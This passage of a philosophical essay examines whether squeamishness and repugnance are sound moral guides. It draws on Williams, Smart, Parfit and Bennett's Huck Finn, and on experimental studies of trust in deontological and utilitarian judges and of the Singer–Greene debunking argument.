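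Hare can also explain why McCloskey's story seems so damaging. We have learned to feel appalled at officials who frame innocent people, and that feeling is an excellent guide for judging real sheriffs. McCloskey asks us to apply it to a sheriff who knows things that no real sheriff knows. Hare thinks that such a story can't refute utilitarianism, because careful utilitarian thought would recommend teaching people the feeling that the story arouses. But this shows only that a utilitarian can account for the feeling. McCloskey can too, by saying that framing an innocent man is unjust and that people can see that it is.

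### Williams on feelings that make way

On the last pages of *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*, Williams argues that a utilitarian can't have what this kind of theory offers. He doesn't think the value of generosity or loyalty lies in its usefulness, and he doubts that anyone can say what human welfare is without mentioning things people care about for non-utilitarian reasons. But he grants for the sake of argument that such dispositions are useful, and asks what follows.

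Someone who is genuinely affectionate or loyal will sometimes act out of affection or loyalty when a utilitarian calculation would favour something else, and he wouldn't wish to be a person who never did. So a utilitarian who wants the world to contain people like this can't also want every act to meet the utilitarian standard.

Williams thinks people overlook this because they assume that someone could take up utilitarian reasoning without changing the rest of his character. On his view, someone who thinks differently about what to do is a different kind of person. Some utilitarians have avoided the difficulty by proposing that an elite understand the theory while everyone else follows ordinary feelings. Williams complains that they never say what kind of society would make this possible.

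A utilitarian might suggest that Jim should keep his horror of killing but set it aside when the captain makes his offer, just as Glover's atheist can ignore his guilt about missing church. Williams replies that somebody who has lost his faith wants to be rid of that guilt for good, whereas neither Jim nor the utilitarian wants Jim to lose his horror of killing. The utilitarian wants Jim to stand by the feeling in general but treat it as a mere nuisance in this case. Williams allows that some feelings can adjust to this kind of demand, especially those about promises and telling the truth, since most people learn from experience when a small lie is harmless. He sees no reason to expect that many other feelings can do so and still keep their importance in a person's life.

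Williams also rejects the easy answer that the squeamish person is a good man who did the wrong thing. When we say that somebody acted wrongly, we often mean that he would have acted differently if he had thought about it better. But the squeamish sheriff thought about it as a man of his character does, and the utilitarian is glad that he has that character. Nor can we mean that parents should bring up their children to avoid the same mistake, because the utilitarian doesn't want parents to do that. The utilitarian has to want a world in which people who ask themselves what is right will give the wrong answer in certain kinds of situation. Williams thinks this puts the theory under great strain, and that utilitarians will be tempted to escape it by valuing such dispositions less, until they are left with people whose only moral motive is utilitarian benevolence.

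### What "wrong" can still mean

Smart's story about Hitler doesn't answer Williams. The rescuer did the wrong thing because he didn't know whom he was rescuing, and he would presumably have stayed on the bank if he had known. The sheriff knows all the facts and refuses anyway.

Derek Parfit, another Oxford philosopher, gives a closer parallel in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A woman, Clare, can either give her child some benefit or give a stranger a much greater one, and she helps her child because she loves him. Parfit thinks a consequentialist can say that she acts wrongly but isn't to blame, because she acts from a love that it would be wrong for her to lose. He calls this "blameless wrongdoing". Calling her act wrong means that she could have done something better, not that she should have thought harder, since she isn't confused about the facts.

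This is consistent. A doctor can recommend a vaccine to everyone and also say that it harmed one particular child, without concluding that the programme was a mistake. The word "harmed" still has its usual meaning. Similarly, a utilitarian can say that squeamishness saves many lives and that on one occasion it led to 300 deaths. But the doctor's remark isn't meant to guide the child, whereas people usually expect a moral theory to guide their actions. If Parfit is right, the theory can imply that Clare ought to help the stranger, but not that she ought to become the sort of person who would. Williams seems right that this makes the theory a much less direct guide to life than it first appears, though not that it leaves the word "wrong" without meaning.

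Hare also answers that people do move between the two levels. The father in Oxford can decide to disappoint his children without loving them less. Jim's case is similar in some ways, because his reluctance to kill conflicts with another good disposition, the desire to save the people in front of him. If the conflict makes him think critically and he decides to shoot, he can do so without losing his horror of killing.

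The answer works less well for George. Jim has to overcome his horror for a minute, but George would have to go to the laboratory every morning for years. His revulsion at chemical weapons might survive, in which case he would be miserable. Or it might wear off, and a chemist who hated such weapons would become used to them. A careful utilitarian would count either outcome against taking the job. That may not be enough to reverse the verdict, but it suggests that how well people can set their feelings aside depends partly on how long they have to do it.

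The sheriff falls somewhere between them. He frames a man only once, but to do it he must fake the evidence, sit through the trial and keep the secret for the rest of his career. The next frame-up would probably come more easily to him.

### Whether people fear the unsqueamish

In the same remark, Smart also predicts that we would dislike and fear someone who could do the right utilitarian act in such a case. *When it takes a bad person to do the right thing* (2013), by Eric Uhlmann, Luke Zhu and David Tannenbaum, reports three psychological studies that tested something very close to this. They found that people can judge an act right and still distrust the person who does it. In one study, participants read about people who threw a dying man overboard to keep a lifeboat from sinking. Participants judged this morally correct but thought worse of the character of those who did it. In the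 other two, a hospital administrator refused to pay for an expensive operation that would save a child, and bought equipment the hospital needed instead. Participants approved of the decision but judged that the administrator lacked empathy.

Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016), in *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, asked whether this kind of distrust affects how people handle money. They recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. Most participants judged strangers by their answers to the footbridge dilemma, in which the only way to stop a runaway trolley from killing five workers is to push a large man off a bridge into its path. One stranger said it was better to save five lives than one, and the other said killing people is just wrong.

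In the first study, 195 participants rated the stranger who refused to push the man as much more moral and trustworthy than the one who would push him. The next two studies used a trust game, in which a participant can send any part of a small sum to a partner. The experimenters multiply whatever she sends, and the partner decides how much to give back, so sending money makes sense only if she trusts the partner. In the second study, 219 participants imagined having 30 cents and sent, on average, about 19 cents to the stranger who wouldn't push and 12 cents to the one who would. The difference was similar in the third study, which used real money. Each participant in that study played with only one of the strangers, which made it harder to guess what the experimenters were looking for.

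Everett and colleagues then changed the dilemma. In the trapdoor version, a switch drops the man onto the track, so nobody has to push him. In the switch version, diverting the trolley onto a side track will kill one worker, whose death does nothing to stop it. They also used a story about an injured soldier caught in a trap, whose commander can either stab him or leave him for the enemy to torture to death.

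| Dilemma | Participants | Sent to the stranger who rejects the killing | Sent to the stranger who accepts it | Preferred partner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Footbridge, imaginary money | 219 | 63% | 40% | Rejects it (80%) |
| Footbridge, real money | 144 | 59% | 40% | Rejects it (74%) |
| Trapdoor | 101 | 67% | 56% | Rejects it (65%) |
| Switch | 122 | 53% | 59% | No clear preference |
| Injured soldier | 145 | 51% | 64% | Accepts it (59%) |

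People evidently don't distrust everyone who would kill for a good result. They trusted the stranger who would stab the soldier more than the one who would leave him. In a further study with 454 participants, the soldier asked either to die or to live, and participants gave better ratings and more money to strangers who wanted to do as he asked. The researchers conclude that people look for signs of respect for others, such as a refusal to use someone as a mere tool, and not simply for a rule against killing.

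This fits the sheriff very well, since he uses a man who has agreed to nothing, but it fits Jim much less well. The captives are begging Jim to accept, and the man he would shoot will die anyway if he refuses, which makes Jim's case more like the soldier's. The experiments didn't include Jim's case, but they suggest that people might not fear him for shooting. If so, Smart's reason for wanting people to be squeamish would be weaker in the very case where Williams thinks the squeamish choice is probably mistaken.

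The studies also bear on Smart's suggestion that a *utilitarian* might want squeamish company. Participants who would push the man generally showed no preference between the two strangers, although in one study they expected the stranger who refused to return more money. Among those who thought that pushing was not wrong at all, 35% would rather have played with someone who refused. So a fair number of those who favoured pushing, though not most, seem to hold the combination of views that Smart recommends. They were not necessarily utilitarians, however. Everett and colleagues point to earlier research in which people who gave such answers were no more impartial than anyone else.

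In another study, 292 participants thought better of a stranger who would push the man if the stranger said the decision was very difficult. But they didn't send him significantly more money, so his reluctance may have improved his reputation more than their willingness to rely on him.

The main result has held up fairly well. In a repeat of the real-money study, 740 participants read either the footbridge or the switch dilemma, and they again placed more trust in the stranger who refused in the footbridge case but not in the switch case. FORRT's entry in an atlas of replications, *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, records one independent attempt, published by Dries Bostyn and Arne Roets in 2017, and counts it as successful. But in *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians*, Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets (2023) conclude that the preference is not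 universal. They point out that researchers had used only a limited set of dilemmas and had not checked whether it matters, for instance, that somebody dies.

People's reactions also depend on which part of utilitarianism somebody accepts. A utilitarian is willing to harm one person to help more people, and counts everyone's welfare equally, including that of strangers abroad. Everett et al. (2018), in *The costs of being consequentialist*, studied reactions to each part separately in four studies with 2,086 participants. People distrusted those who would harm one person to save others, whatever the relationship. They were also wary of strict impartiality in a friend or a spouse, but not in a political leader.

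In *Moral dilemmas and trust in leaders during a global health crisis* (2021), Jim Everett and a large international team tested the same distinction with 23,929 people in 22 countries during the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants judged leaders by their positions on pandemic dilemmas. Some dilemmas concerned sacrificing some people's interests for the sake of others, as in deciding who should get a ventilator. Others concerned whether a country should keep medical supplies for its own citizens or send them wherever they would do most good. Of the participants, 17,591 rated how far they trusted the leaders, and 12,638 chose a leader to look after money for charity. On both measures, leaders lost trust if they supported harming some people to help more, and gained it if they supported helping everyone equally. If this is right, the public objects to a leader's willingness to harm some people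 for the benefit of others, not to Smart's "generalized benevolence".

Simon Myers and Jim Everett found a similar distrust of advisers in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian and distrust utilitarian moral advisors* (2025). Participants were less willing to trust advice based on utilitarian principles, whether it came from a person or from an AI system.

People may nevertheless want a tough person for some jobs. *The Effects of Social Perception on Moral Judgment* (2021) reports that participants associated people who reject such sacrifices with warmth and people who accept them with competence. Everett and colleagues observe that we may look for different qualities in a lawyer than in somebody we love.

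### Whether the squeamish deserve the trust

These experiments mostly measure what people believe about the squeamish. Smart made the stronger claim that the tough sheriff really would be dangerous. Everett and colleagues note that their results leave open whether people who reject such sacrifices are in fact more trustworthy.

There are reasons to expect people who refuse to push the man to be more trustworthy. Their refusal may be a sign of something hard to fake, such as a strong aversion to hurting people. Professing strict rules may also be riskier for a dishonest person than for an honest one. If I tell everyone that lying is always wrong and they catch me in a lie, I look like a hypocrite, whereas if I had said that lying is sometimes justified, I could probably find an excuse. In Edge's published conversation *Inferring Trustworthiness From Moral Decision Making*, the psychologist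 Daniel Kahneman says you can't fully trust a consequentialist, because under some circumstances he might decide to break the rule in his dealings with you. Kahneman also asks Molly Crockett, who co-wrote the 2016 study, whether people like deontology or just trustworthiness. She answers that we can't see inside other people's heads, so we infer how trustworthy they are from their judgements and decisions.

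It may well be wrong to infer that people are more trustworthy because they are morally reluctant. *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma are perceived to be more prosocial in economic games than they actually are* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants answered the trapdoor dilemma and then played the trust game both as senders, which showed how much they trusted others, and as receivers, which showed how trustworthy they were. Participants expected those who refused to open the trapdoor to be more trustworthy than those who opened it, but they were not.

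This is a problem for anyone who wants to choose business partners by asking them about trolleys, but a smaller one for Smart. He was afraid of someone who could have an innocent man executed, whereas a player who keeps a few cents is a little selfish. It is quite possible that squeamish people are no more generous than others with small sums and are still much less likely to do something monstrous.

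Daniel Bartels and David Pizarro come nearer to Smart's fear in *The mismeasure of morals* (2011). They gave about 200 students a set of sacrificial dilemmas and several personality questionnaires. The students who were more willing to accept the sacrifices scored higher for psychopathy, Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate people) and the feeling that life is meaningless. Bartels and Pizarro objected to treating utilitarian answers as a mark of sound moral judgement, since this would make people with rather nasty characters look like the best moral thinkers. They did not conclude that utilitarianism is false. Everett and colleagues cite later work in which people who accepted such sacrifices were also less averse to harming others in everyday situations, where no greater good was at stake.

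So there is some evidence that Smart was right about the traits that go with a lack of squeamishness. But someone may be willing to push the man because he cares about the five workers, or because killing doesn't bother him much, and we can't learn from the questionnaires how many people there are of each kind. Suppose that 700 people in 1,000 refuse to push the man and 300 accept, and that 2% of those who refuse and 6% of those who accept are dangerous. Those who accept are three times as likely to be dangerous, but a utilitarian who avoided all of them would avoid 282 harmless people to escape 18 dangerous ones, and there would still be 14 dangerous people among those he didn't avoid. The answers are also about imaginary cases, and a man who says he would push somebody off a bridge has not shown that he could bring himself to do it, which was the ability that worried Smart.

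Even if squeamishness were a perfectly reliable sign of good character, that would not show that the sheriff should refuse. The participants who read about the lifeboat thought badly of the people who threw the dying man overboard, but also thought they had done the right thing. Officials need the public's trust, which could give a utilitarian a reason to defend the sheriff's refusal, but McCloskey stipulates that nobody will find out. If the sheriff refuses because he wants to look trustworthy, he has the same motive as Gerald, who turned down the laboratory job with his friends in mind.

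The evidence is more useful to people choosing a sheriff. They don't know what he will be tempted to do in office, and a strong reluctance to harm innocent people is probably one of the better signs they have. A utilitarian voter could reasonably choose the squeamish candidate, but she would have to accept that if he faced a riot like the one McCloskey describes, he would fail to do what she thought he ought to do.

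## Whether repugnance is evidence that an act is wrong

A voter who picks the squeamish candidate for sheriff treats the candidate's reluctance to frame an innocent man as evidence of his character. The candidate himself may treat his revulsion as evidence that framing the man would be wrong, much as a sour smell is evidence that milk has gone off. Williams's view that such feelings express judgements doesn't settle whether the candidate is right to do this, because a judgement can be badly mistaken, as the prejudiced nurse's is. A utilitarian who wants to dismiss the feeling needs a reason to think it a bad guide that doesn't count equally against the feelings he relies on himself.

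### Smart on conditioned feelings

Many philosophers test a moral principle by applying it to particular cases and seeing whether the results feel acceptable. In Smart and Williams, Smart recalls that when he wrote the first version of his essay, he was inclined to reject this method and to count any clash between utilitarianism and common moral feeling against the feeling. He preferred to start from the general principle and use it to test particular feelings. He granted that people have feelings that go against utility, but suggested that perhaps they should discount them as far as possible, since they may come from moral conditioning in childhood.

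Smart concedes that approval of the utilitarian principle may come from conditioning too, since parents who teach a child not to tell lies usually also teach her to think of other people. It wouldn't help to show that benevolence is natural and the other feelings artificial. Smart says that inferring an attitude's correctness from its naturalness would commit the naturalistic fallacy, the mistake of deducing what ought to be from what is.

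Smart also appeals to generality. In science, observation reports are, roughly speaking, more secure than the theories they test, so it makes sense to give up a theory that conflicts with them. Smart doubts that ethics works this way, and asks why our particular moral feelings should count for more than our general ones. But one could equally ask why they should count for less. Somebody may agree that people should always say what they think, then change his mind when he remembers the last funeral he went to, because the principle had appealed to him partly through his not having thought of such cases.

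Smart thinks that ultimate moral principles express attitudes, so he can't say that Jim's horror misrepresents the moral facts, though he can say that Jim's attitudes are inconsistent. In Smart's example, "Boo to snakes" is inconsistent with "Hurrah for reptiles". Jim has the same sort of problem if he is in favour of whatever saves the most lives and against shooting the captive. But he could become consistent by giving up either attitude, so Smart can only hope that Jim's benevolence is the stronger feeling.

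By 1973 Smart reported some tendency to test feelings by principles and some tendency to test principles by feelings. He says McCloskey's example of the sheriff makes him more sympathetic to the second method. He compares himself to G.E. Moore, who felt both that he was right and his opponent Charles Stevenson wrong, and the reverse. Smart thinks his own indecision may be harder to cure because it is a matter of feeling, not intellect. He suggests that people have probably gone through many incompatible kinds of moral conditioning, so there may be no ethical system that satisfies even one person in all his moods.

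### The debunking argument of Singer and Greene

To do better than Smart, a utilitarian has to find something wrong with the origin of Jim's horror that isn't also wrong with the origin of benevolence. This would be a debunking argument, which holds that a belief or feeling deserves no trust because of how it came about. The best-known version is in *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005), by the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer, and *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul*, by Joshua Greene, a psychologist trained in philosophy.

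Greene explains the strategy with a story about a friend, Alice, who reports back after every date. She praises one man's wit and complains that another is self-absorbed. After scores of dates, you notice that she has liked every man who was at least six foot four and nobody shorter. Alice sincerely believes she cares about wit and kindness, but her reasons look like rationalisations. You found this out without examining any of them, by noticing that height predicts her verdicts and has no plausible connection with the reasons she gives.

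Singer discusses an example from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt. Julie and Mark, a brother and sister on holiday, decide to make love once, using two kinds of contraception. They enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people quickly say that this was wrong. They mention the danger of inbreeding, and then remember the contraception. They suggest that the pair might suffer emotionally, although in the story this doesn't happen. Many end up saying they can't explain why but just know it's wrong. Since they keep their judgment after giving up their reasons, the reasons evidently didn't produce it.

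Both writers then turn to the trolley cases. Most people would divert the trolley onto one worker to save five, but wouldn't push the large man off the footbridge. Philosophers have tried to justify the difference, for example by saying that pushing the man uses him as a means. But suppose that the side track loops back to the five workers, and that the trolley will stop only because it hits a large man on the loop. Diverting it would then use him as a means, and most people still think it acceptable. Greene stopped looking for a justification and asked what causes the difference. With evolution added, the argument goes roughly as follows:

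1. The thought of killing somebody at close quarters sets off a strong automatic emotion, and the thought of killing him with a switch does not. This is why people condemn pushing the man but accept diverting the trolley.
2. People have this emotion because, for most of the time in which humans evolved, they could hurt each other only at close quarters.
3. It makes no moral difference whether a killing happens at close quarters.
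4. So the emotion responds to something morally irrelevant, and is no evidence that pushing the man is wrong.
5. The judgement that five deaths are worse than one doesn't depend on an emotion of this kind.
6. So we should trust that judgement, and push the man.

Singer argues that it makes no moral difference whether someone was killed in a way that was possible a million years ago or in a way that became possible only in the past two hundred years. He admits that the judgement that five deaths are worse than one may also be an intuition, but he calls it a rational one. Evolution gives people a special concern for relatives and for those who return favours, but he doesn't think it would have produced a concern for mankind in general.

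Greene suspects that all moral judgement, including utilitarian judgement, needs some emotion. He suspects that the emotion behind utilitarian judgements works like a currency, which we can add up and trade off, while the emotion behind refusing to push a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley works like an alarm. This fits what happens in ethics classes. A student who thinks it obvious that we should do the most good hears about the footbridge and declares that the man has an inviolable right. When the teacher adds that the trolley is heading for a detonator that will set off a nuclear bomb and kill half a million people, the student becomes less sure that the right is inviolable.

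According to Greene, philosophers who claim to derive rights and duties from reason alone have to explain why their theories happen to forbid what we find upsetting and allow what we don't. Retribution is one example, since many people want wrongdoers to suffer even when punishing them does no good. Greene thinks this desire evolved because it helped keep people cooperating, and that it persists even where it doesn't help. It would be odd if evolution had also, by luck, led people to the truth about what criminals deserve.

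The argument does more to undermine Jim's reluctance than George's. Jim would have to aim a gun at a bound man a few feet away, which is roughly the kind of case Greene has in mind. George would work at a bench, and any victims of his chemicals would be far away and perhaps not yet born. If people recoiled only from killing at close range, it would be hard to explain why George minds so much.

Singer also needs a further step to conclude that we should push, even if we can know by reason alone that five deaths are worse than one. Comparing the outcomes does not settle what we may do to bring about the better one. Jim can agree that twenty deaths are worse than one and still deny that he may kill one person to prevent them.

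### What the experiments measured

The evidence began with a brain-imaging study that Greene and four colleagues published in 2001. They scanned two groups of nine volunteers who were judging whether the actions in short dilemmas were appropriate. Brain areas associated with emotion were more active during dilemmas that involved "personal" harm, such as the footbridge case, than during the others. They had also predicted that people would take longer to approve of a personal harm than to reject it, because they would have to overcome an emotional response. Answers of "appropriate" took 6.8 seconds on average, and answers of "inappropriate" took 5.0.

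But the personal dilemmas varied widely. One asked whether an architect should push his unpleasant boss off a building to be rid of him. Nearly everyone quickly said no, which lowered the average time for refusals. When Greene's group later left out cases like this one, the difference in response times was no longer reliable. Other researchers reanalysed the original data and concluded that it did not support the prediction. Guy Kahane and Nicholas Shackel had five professional moral philosophers sort the dilemmas, and most of the five saw a conflict between utilitarian and deontological options in only 5 of the 19 personal dilemmas. So the response times are poor evidence that utilitarians reason while other people merely react. The difference in brain activity is better supported.

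A 2009 study by Greene and five colleagues asked more precisely what the feeling responds to. Different people read different versions of the footbridge case:

| How the agent kills the man to save five | Judged it acceptable |
| --- | --- |
| Pushes him with bare hands | 31% |
| Pushes him with a pole | 33% |
| Opens a trapdoor with a switch beside him | 59% |
| Opens a trapdoor with a switch some distance away | 63% |

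Touching the man made almost no difference, and neither did distance. Judgments seemed to depend on whether the agent's own muscles supplied the force, which the researchers call "personal force". That factor looks morally irrelevant. If Jim were told that he could shoot the captive by pressing a button instead of pulling a trigger, he would hardly say that this changed everything.

In the same study, however, personal force made a difference only when the agent meant to use the victim's body to stop the trolley. Most people accepted his running to reach a switch when he knew he would knock a man off the footbridge on the way, but the man's fall did nothing to stop the trolley. The feeling therefore depends partly on whether the agent uses the harm as a means or only foresees it, and many philosophers think this difference matters. A 2022 replication led by Bence Bago covered 45 countries.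 The effect of personal force appeared in every group of cultures, but the evidence that force and intention interact was inconclusive outside the Western ones.

The 2009 study also found that people who doubted that killing the man would save the five were more likely to call it wrong. Their answers may have reflected that doubt, which Williams's "reliable choice" is meant to exclude. Some of what looks like squeamishness is probably a reasonable suspicion that the plan won't work.

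Fiery Cushman and three colleagues (2012) tested whether people are averse to violent acts even when they expect no harm. They asked volunteers to carry out pretend acts of violence, such as firing a fake gun into the experimenter's face, after explaining how each trick worked. The volunteers' blood vessels narrowed, a sign of stress, more than when they watched somebody else do the same or made harmless movements that took as much effort. The researchers also found that people whose blood vessels reacted more strongly to stress were less willing to endorse killing one person to save others in a dilemma.

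The experiment is a problem for anyone who trusts his horror at shooting. If a person's body reacts to a gun he knows is fake, it would presumably react in much the same way to a real one, whether or not firing it would save nineteen people. But the volunteers presumably didn't conclude that they were doing something wrong. They felt the aversion, understood where it came from and carried on. Jim's horror may contain the same bodily reaction, together with the thought that he would be killing a man. The experiment gives him a good reason to discount the reaction, but it has no bearing on the thought.

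People also don't always do what they say they would do. Dries Bostyn and two colleagues (2018) told participants that five mice in a cage were about to get a painful electric shock, and that they could press a button to divert it to a single mouse in another cage. The shock was fake, but the participants didn't know this. Of those who thought the choice was real, 84% pressed the button. Of a separate group who only imagined the situation, 66% said they would. Participants' answers to trolley-style dilemmas didn't predict what they did, but did predict something about how they felt while deciding. Shocking a mouse is very different from killing a captive, but the study suggests that psychologists who ask people about imaginary killings may learn more about their feelings than about their conduct.

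### Berker's reply

The philosopher Selim Berker argues that even if Greene's psychology is right, it doesn't support the conclusions that Singer and Greene draw from it. He begins with some quick versions of their argument that he thinks readers may be tempted to find in their papers. One is that emotions are bad guides and reasoning is a good one. But many philosophers have thought that emotions help us to see what matters, and Greene himself allows that utilitarian judgements involve emotion. On a more careful version, emotional judgements are heuristics, mental short cuts that often go wrong. But we can tell that short cuts in arithmetic are unreliable because we can check the answers, and in ethics people disagree about what the right answers are.

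Another quick argument against treating repugnance as evidence is that the feeling evolved in circumstances unlike ours. Berker replies that evolution presumably also produced, directly or indirectly, our capacities for utilitarian judgement and mathematics. Singer hopes to separate judgements with an evolutionary origin from those with a rational basis, but this assumes that no judgement can have both.

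That leaves step 3, the claim that the feeling responds to something morally irrelevant. Berker takes this to be the real argument, and points out that no experiment could establish it. Brain scans may show that people react more strongly to pushing someone than to flipping a switch, but somebody still has to judge that the difference doesn't matter morally. Singer and Greene agree that they need such a moral premise, and Singer says that Greene's data can't by themselves prove any moral view right or wrong.

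Berker says that no reasonable philosopher thinks it matters in itself whether one kills with bare hands or from a distance, but deontologists will deny that their judgements depend on anything so crude. The American philosopher Frances Kamm describes five people sitting on a huge revolving tray in the path of a trolley. Pushing the tray swings them to safety but crushes a bystander. Kamm thinks this is permissible, although the person who pushes the tray kills at close quarters with his own muscles. So closeness can't fully explain deontologists' judgements, and we can't tell whether the factor behind them is morally irrelevant until somebody identifies it. If it is something like using a person who hasn't consented, many people will think that it matters a great deal.

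Berker adds that a deontologist could reverse the argument and object that utilitarian judgements ignore things that matter, such as the separateness of the people whose welfare we add up. Each side would then be relying on its own view of what is relevant, as it did before the brain research. If we already knew that closeness was irrelevant, we could discount a feeling that responded to it without knowing which part of the brain produced that feeling.

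This seems right about where the moral premise comes from, but it may understate the role of the science. Alice would agree that height has nothing to do with wit, but she didn't know that height was driving her verdicts, and only the record of her dates could show her that. Similarly, Jim may be sure that muscular force is irrelevant without realising how much it affects him. Berker allows that neuroscience can suggest where to look for such influences. Greene has published notes replying to Berker. In a 2014 article, *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality*, he compares moral emotions to a camera's automatic settings, which work well for ordinary scenes, and argues that we should rely on them less when a problem is unfamiliar.

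### Intuition as a skill

Peter Railton, a consequentialist, has defended moral intuition against the view that it is a primitive alarm. He thinks that the emotional system learns by comparing expectations with outcomes, and that over the years a person builds up a sense of how people are likely to feel and behave. An experienced nurse may sense that a patient is getting worse before she can say why, and nobody thinks her worry is worthless because it came quickly. *The Epistemology of Ethical Intuitions* cites a similar view by James Woodward and John Allman as an alternative to Singer's. On their account, intuitive emotional reactions are harmless short cuts.

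Singer's own evidence gives some support to the view that repugnance is evidence of wrongness. He describes patients with damage to a region at the front of the brain who reason as well as before but no longer react to scenes of injury and death. The neurologist Antonio Damasio described one patient's predicament as "To know, but not to feel." These patients break ordinary moral and social rules more often, and two people who suffered the damage early in life lied, stole and acted violently without remorse. Being able to reason without these feelings evidently doesn't make people better judges of right and wrong.

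A skill, however, needs practice that shows people their mistakes. The nurse finds out the next day whether the patient got worse. Most of us have often hurt somebody's feelings and seen the result, which has helped correct our sense of what is cruel. Nobody has had this kind of practice at shooting one captive to save nineteen. If Railton is right, Jim's feelings should be a good guide to whether the man is terrified and the captain is dangerous, but a poorer guide to how he should respond to the offer. George's case is mixed, because he has no experience of weapons laboratories but may well know what happens to people who spend years on work they despise.

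Greene's advice to rely less on automatic reactions in unfamiliar cases is therefore fairly close to what Railton's view implies. They disagree mainly about how much people have learned and how far that learning carries over to new cases. But people don't get feedback on their deliberate calculations about captains and captives either. When a case is strange enough, feelings and calculations are both unreliable, so distrusting a feeling is not by itself a reason to trust the calculation.

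### Yuk

People are called squeamish for objecting to cloning and genetic engineering as well as for being reluctant to hurt others. Opponents of these techniques often call them unnatural or revolting, and supporters reply that this is only the "yuk factor". The English philosopher Mary Midgley objected to the word "only". She thought that feeling and reason are not opposed, because strong feelings usually come with thoughts that people can try to put into words. Someone who says "yuk" to a new kind of animal may mean that its makers are treating living things as raw material. That person should be asked to state the claim, which may or may not turn out to be true.

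Leon Kass, an American physician and bioethicist, argued in a 1997 essay against human cloning that in some important cases, such as father-daughter incest and cannibalism, repugnance expresses a wisdom that people can't fully put into words. He thought that someone who could cite only health risks as a reason to condemn incest would have missed the point. Kass conceded that revulsion isn't an argument, and that people now calmly accept some things that used to revolt them.

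That concession is hard to limit. Many people once felt about marriage between black and white Americans as Kass felt about cloning, and they too could have claimed a wisdom too deep for words. The story of Julie and Mark raises the same difficulty. Singer reads people's failure to find a reason as a sign that there isn't one, and Kass could read it as a sign that the reason lies deeper than they can reach. But if nothing could count against the feeling, it can't be evidence, because a person who would have it whether or not the act was wrong can't learn from it which is true.

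The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum thinks that disgust is an especially poor guide to whether an act is wrong. She doesn't dismiss emotions in general, and thinks people can defend anger at an injury with reasons that others can share. On her account, disgust is about contamination and draws on a wish not to be an animal that decays and dies. People will refuse a glass of juice after someone has dipped a sterilised cockroach in it, even though they know it is safe. Societies have directed the same emotion at Jews, women, gay men and members of low castes, describing them as slimy or unclean. Nussbaum concludes that disgust is no basis for law.

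Her distinction shows what was wrong with the nurse who hates touching his minority patients. He is revolted by the patients themselves, as something dirty, while Jim is horrified by what he would do to a man, partly on the man's behalf. The two feelings may be equally strong, and either the nurse or Jim may say he just can't do it. But Jim's horror is based on a reason the man himself could recognise, that he would die, while the nurse's patients have no reason to want him to act on his revulsion.

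Repugnance can mix moral concern with discomfort at the unfamiliar. A person appalled by experiments on human embryos may be reacting to the embryos or to the laboratory, and may not know which. One way to find out is to see whether the feeling fades with familiarity. Medical students usually stop minding corpses, and the public largely stopped minding test-tube babies after some had been born. Disgust that fades in this way was probably a reaction to strangeness. The test works less well for horror at hurting people, since torturers also get used to their work, and nobody takes that as a sign that torture is acceptable. People who got used to test-tube babies learned something about them, such as that they were ordinary children, but it is hard to name anything a torturer learns about his victims that would show the horror was mistaken.

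### Huck Finn and Heinrich Himmler

In *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, Jonathan Bennett (1974) examines what happens when decent feelings conflict with a bad morality. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck helps his friend, an enslaved man also called Jim, escape down the Mississippi on a raft. As they near the place where Jim will be free, Huck's conscience troubles him for helping to take property from Miss Watson, who has never harmed him. When Jim talks of stealing his own children out of slavery, Huck is shocked and sets off in a canoe to report him. Jim calls after him that he is the best friend he ever had, and Huck feels sick. Two men hunting for runaways ask Huck who is on the raft. He tries to tell them, finds that he can't, and says that the man is white.

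Bennett points out that Huck has arguments on the side of his conscience, about ownership, gratitude and honesty, but none on the side of his sympathy. He doesn't decide that slavery is wrong, or that friendship matters more than property. He thinks he has been weak and wicked, and concludes that there is no point in trying to do right. In the terms of the squeamishness charge, Huck knows what he ought to do and can't bring himself to do it, but he is plainly right not to turn Jim in.

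Williams answered the charge by saying that a feeling may express a judgement. Bennett insists that sympathy is not a judgement, and Huck's feeling contradicts every judgement he would be willing to defend. So a feeling can favour the right act even when the person who has it can't endorse it. *Mr Bennett on Huckleberry Finn* (1975), a reply in the same journal, describes a drawback of this view. If sympathy beats morality, the result may be good, but on Bennett's account it is also a victory of irrationality over reason.

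Bennett's other example is Heinrich Himmler, who ran the SS and the concentration camps. In a speech to SS generals, Himmler discussed the extermination of the Jews and what it was like to see hundreds of corpses lying together. He praised his men for having "stuck it out" and remained "decent fellows". He wanted them to keep their human sympathies but act against them, without becoming brutes who felt nothing or breaking down. Himmler suffered from nausea and stomach convulsions, which his doctor attributed to this inner conflict. Bennett thinks Himmler was following a morality, though a vile one, and that it was a tragedy that he followed his principles over his sympathies.

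Himmler's speech uncomfortably resembles the advice that a utilitarian gives Williams's Jim, which is to keep the horror of killing but not let it stop him. The resemblance alone would be an unfair objection to utilitarianism, since a theory that counts everyone's welfare equally condemns Himmler as firmly as any theory could. He told the generals that he did not care whether other nations lived in prosperity or starved. Utilitarianism also condemns slavery, so a utilitarian can say that Huck needed a better principle, which would have brought his conscience into agreement with his sympathy.

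That is true, but Huck didn't have the better principle, and his only evidence that his own was bad was the sick feeling he got from following it. Himmler had the same evidence and ignored it. Under a rule that people should discount every feeling that conflicts with their principles, both men should have carried on. Bennett's third example, the eighteenth-century American theologian Jonathan Edwards, shows where this rule leads. Edwards taught that God justly condemns many people to eternal torment, and that the saints in heaven will see their suffering and feel no pity, because they will know that pity would not be fitting. Bennett finds no sign that this troubled Edwards, and calls his morality worse than Himmler's. Someone who has brought his feelings fully into line with his principles has lost his best chance of noticing that the principles are wrong.

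Bennett doesn't claim that sympathy is infallible. A mother whose sick child screams at the sight of the doctor may want to send the doctor away, but she would be wrong to do so. She should follow her principles here, because they take account of what will happen to the child later, which her sympathy leaves out. Huck's principles, by contrast, leave out almost everything about his friend.

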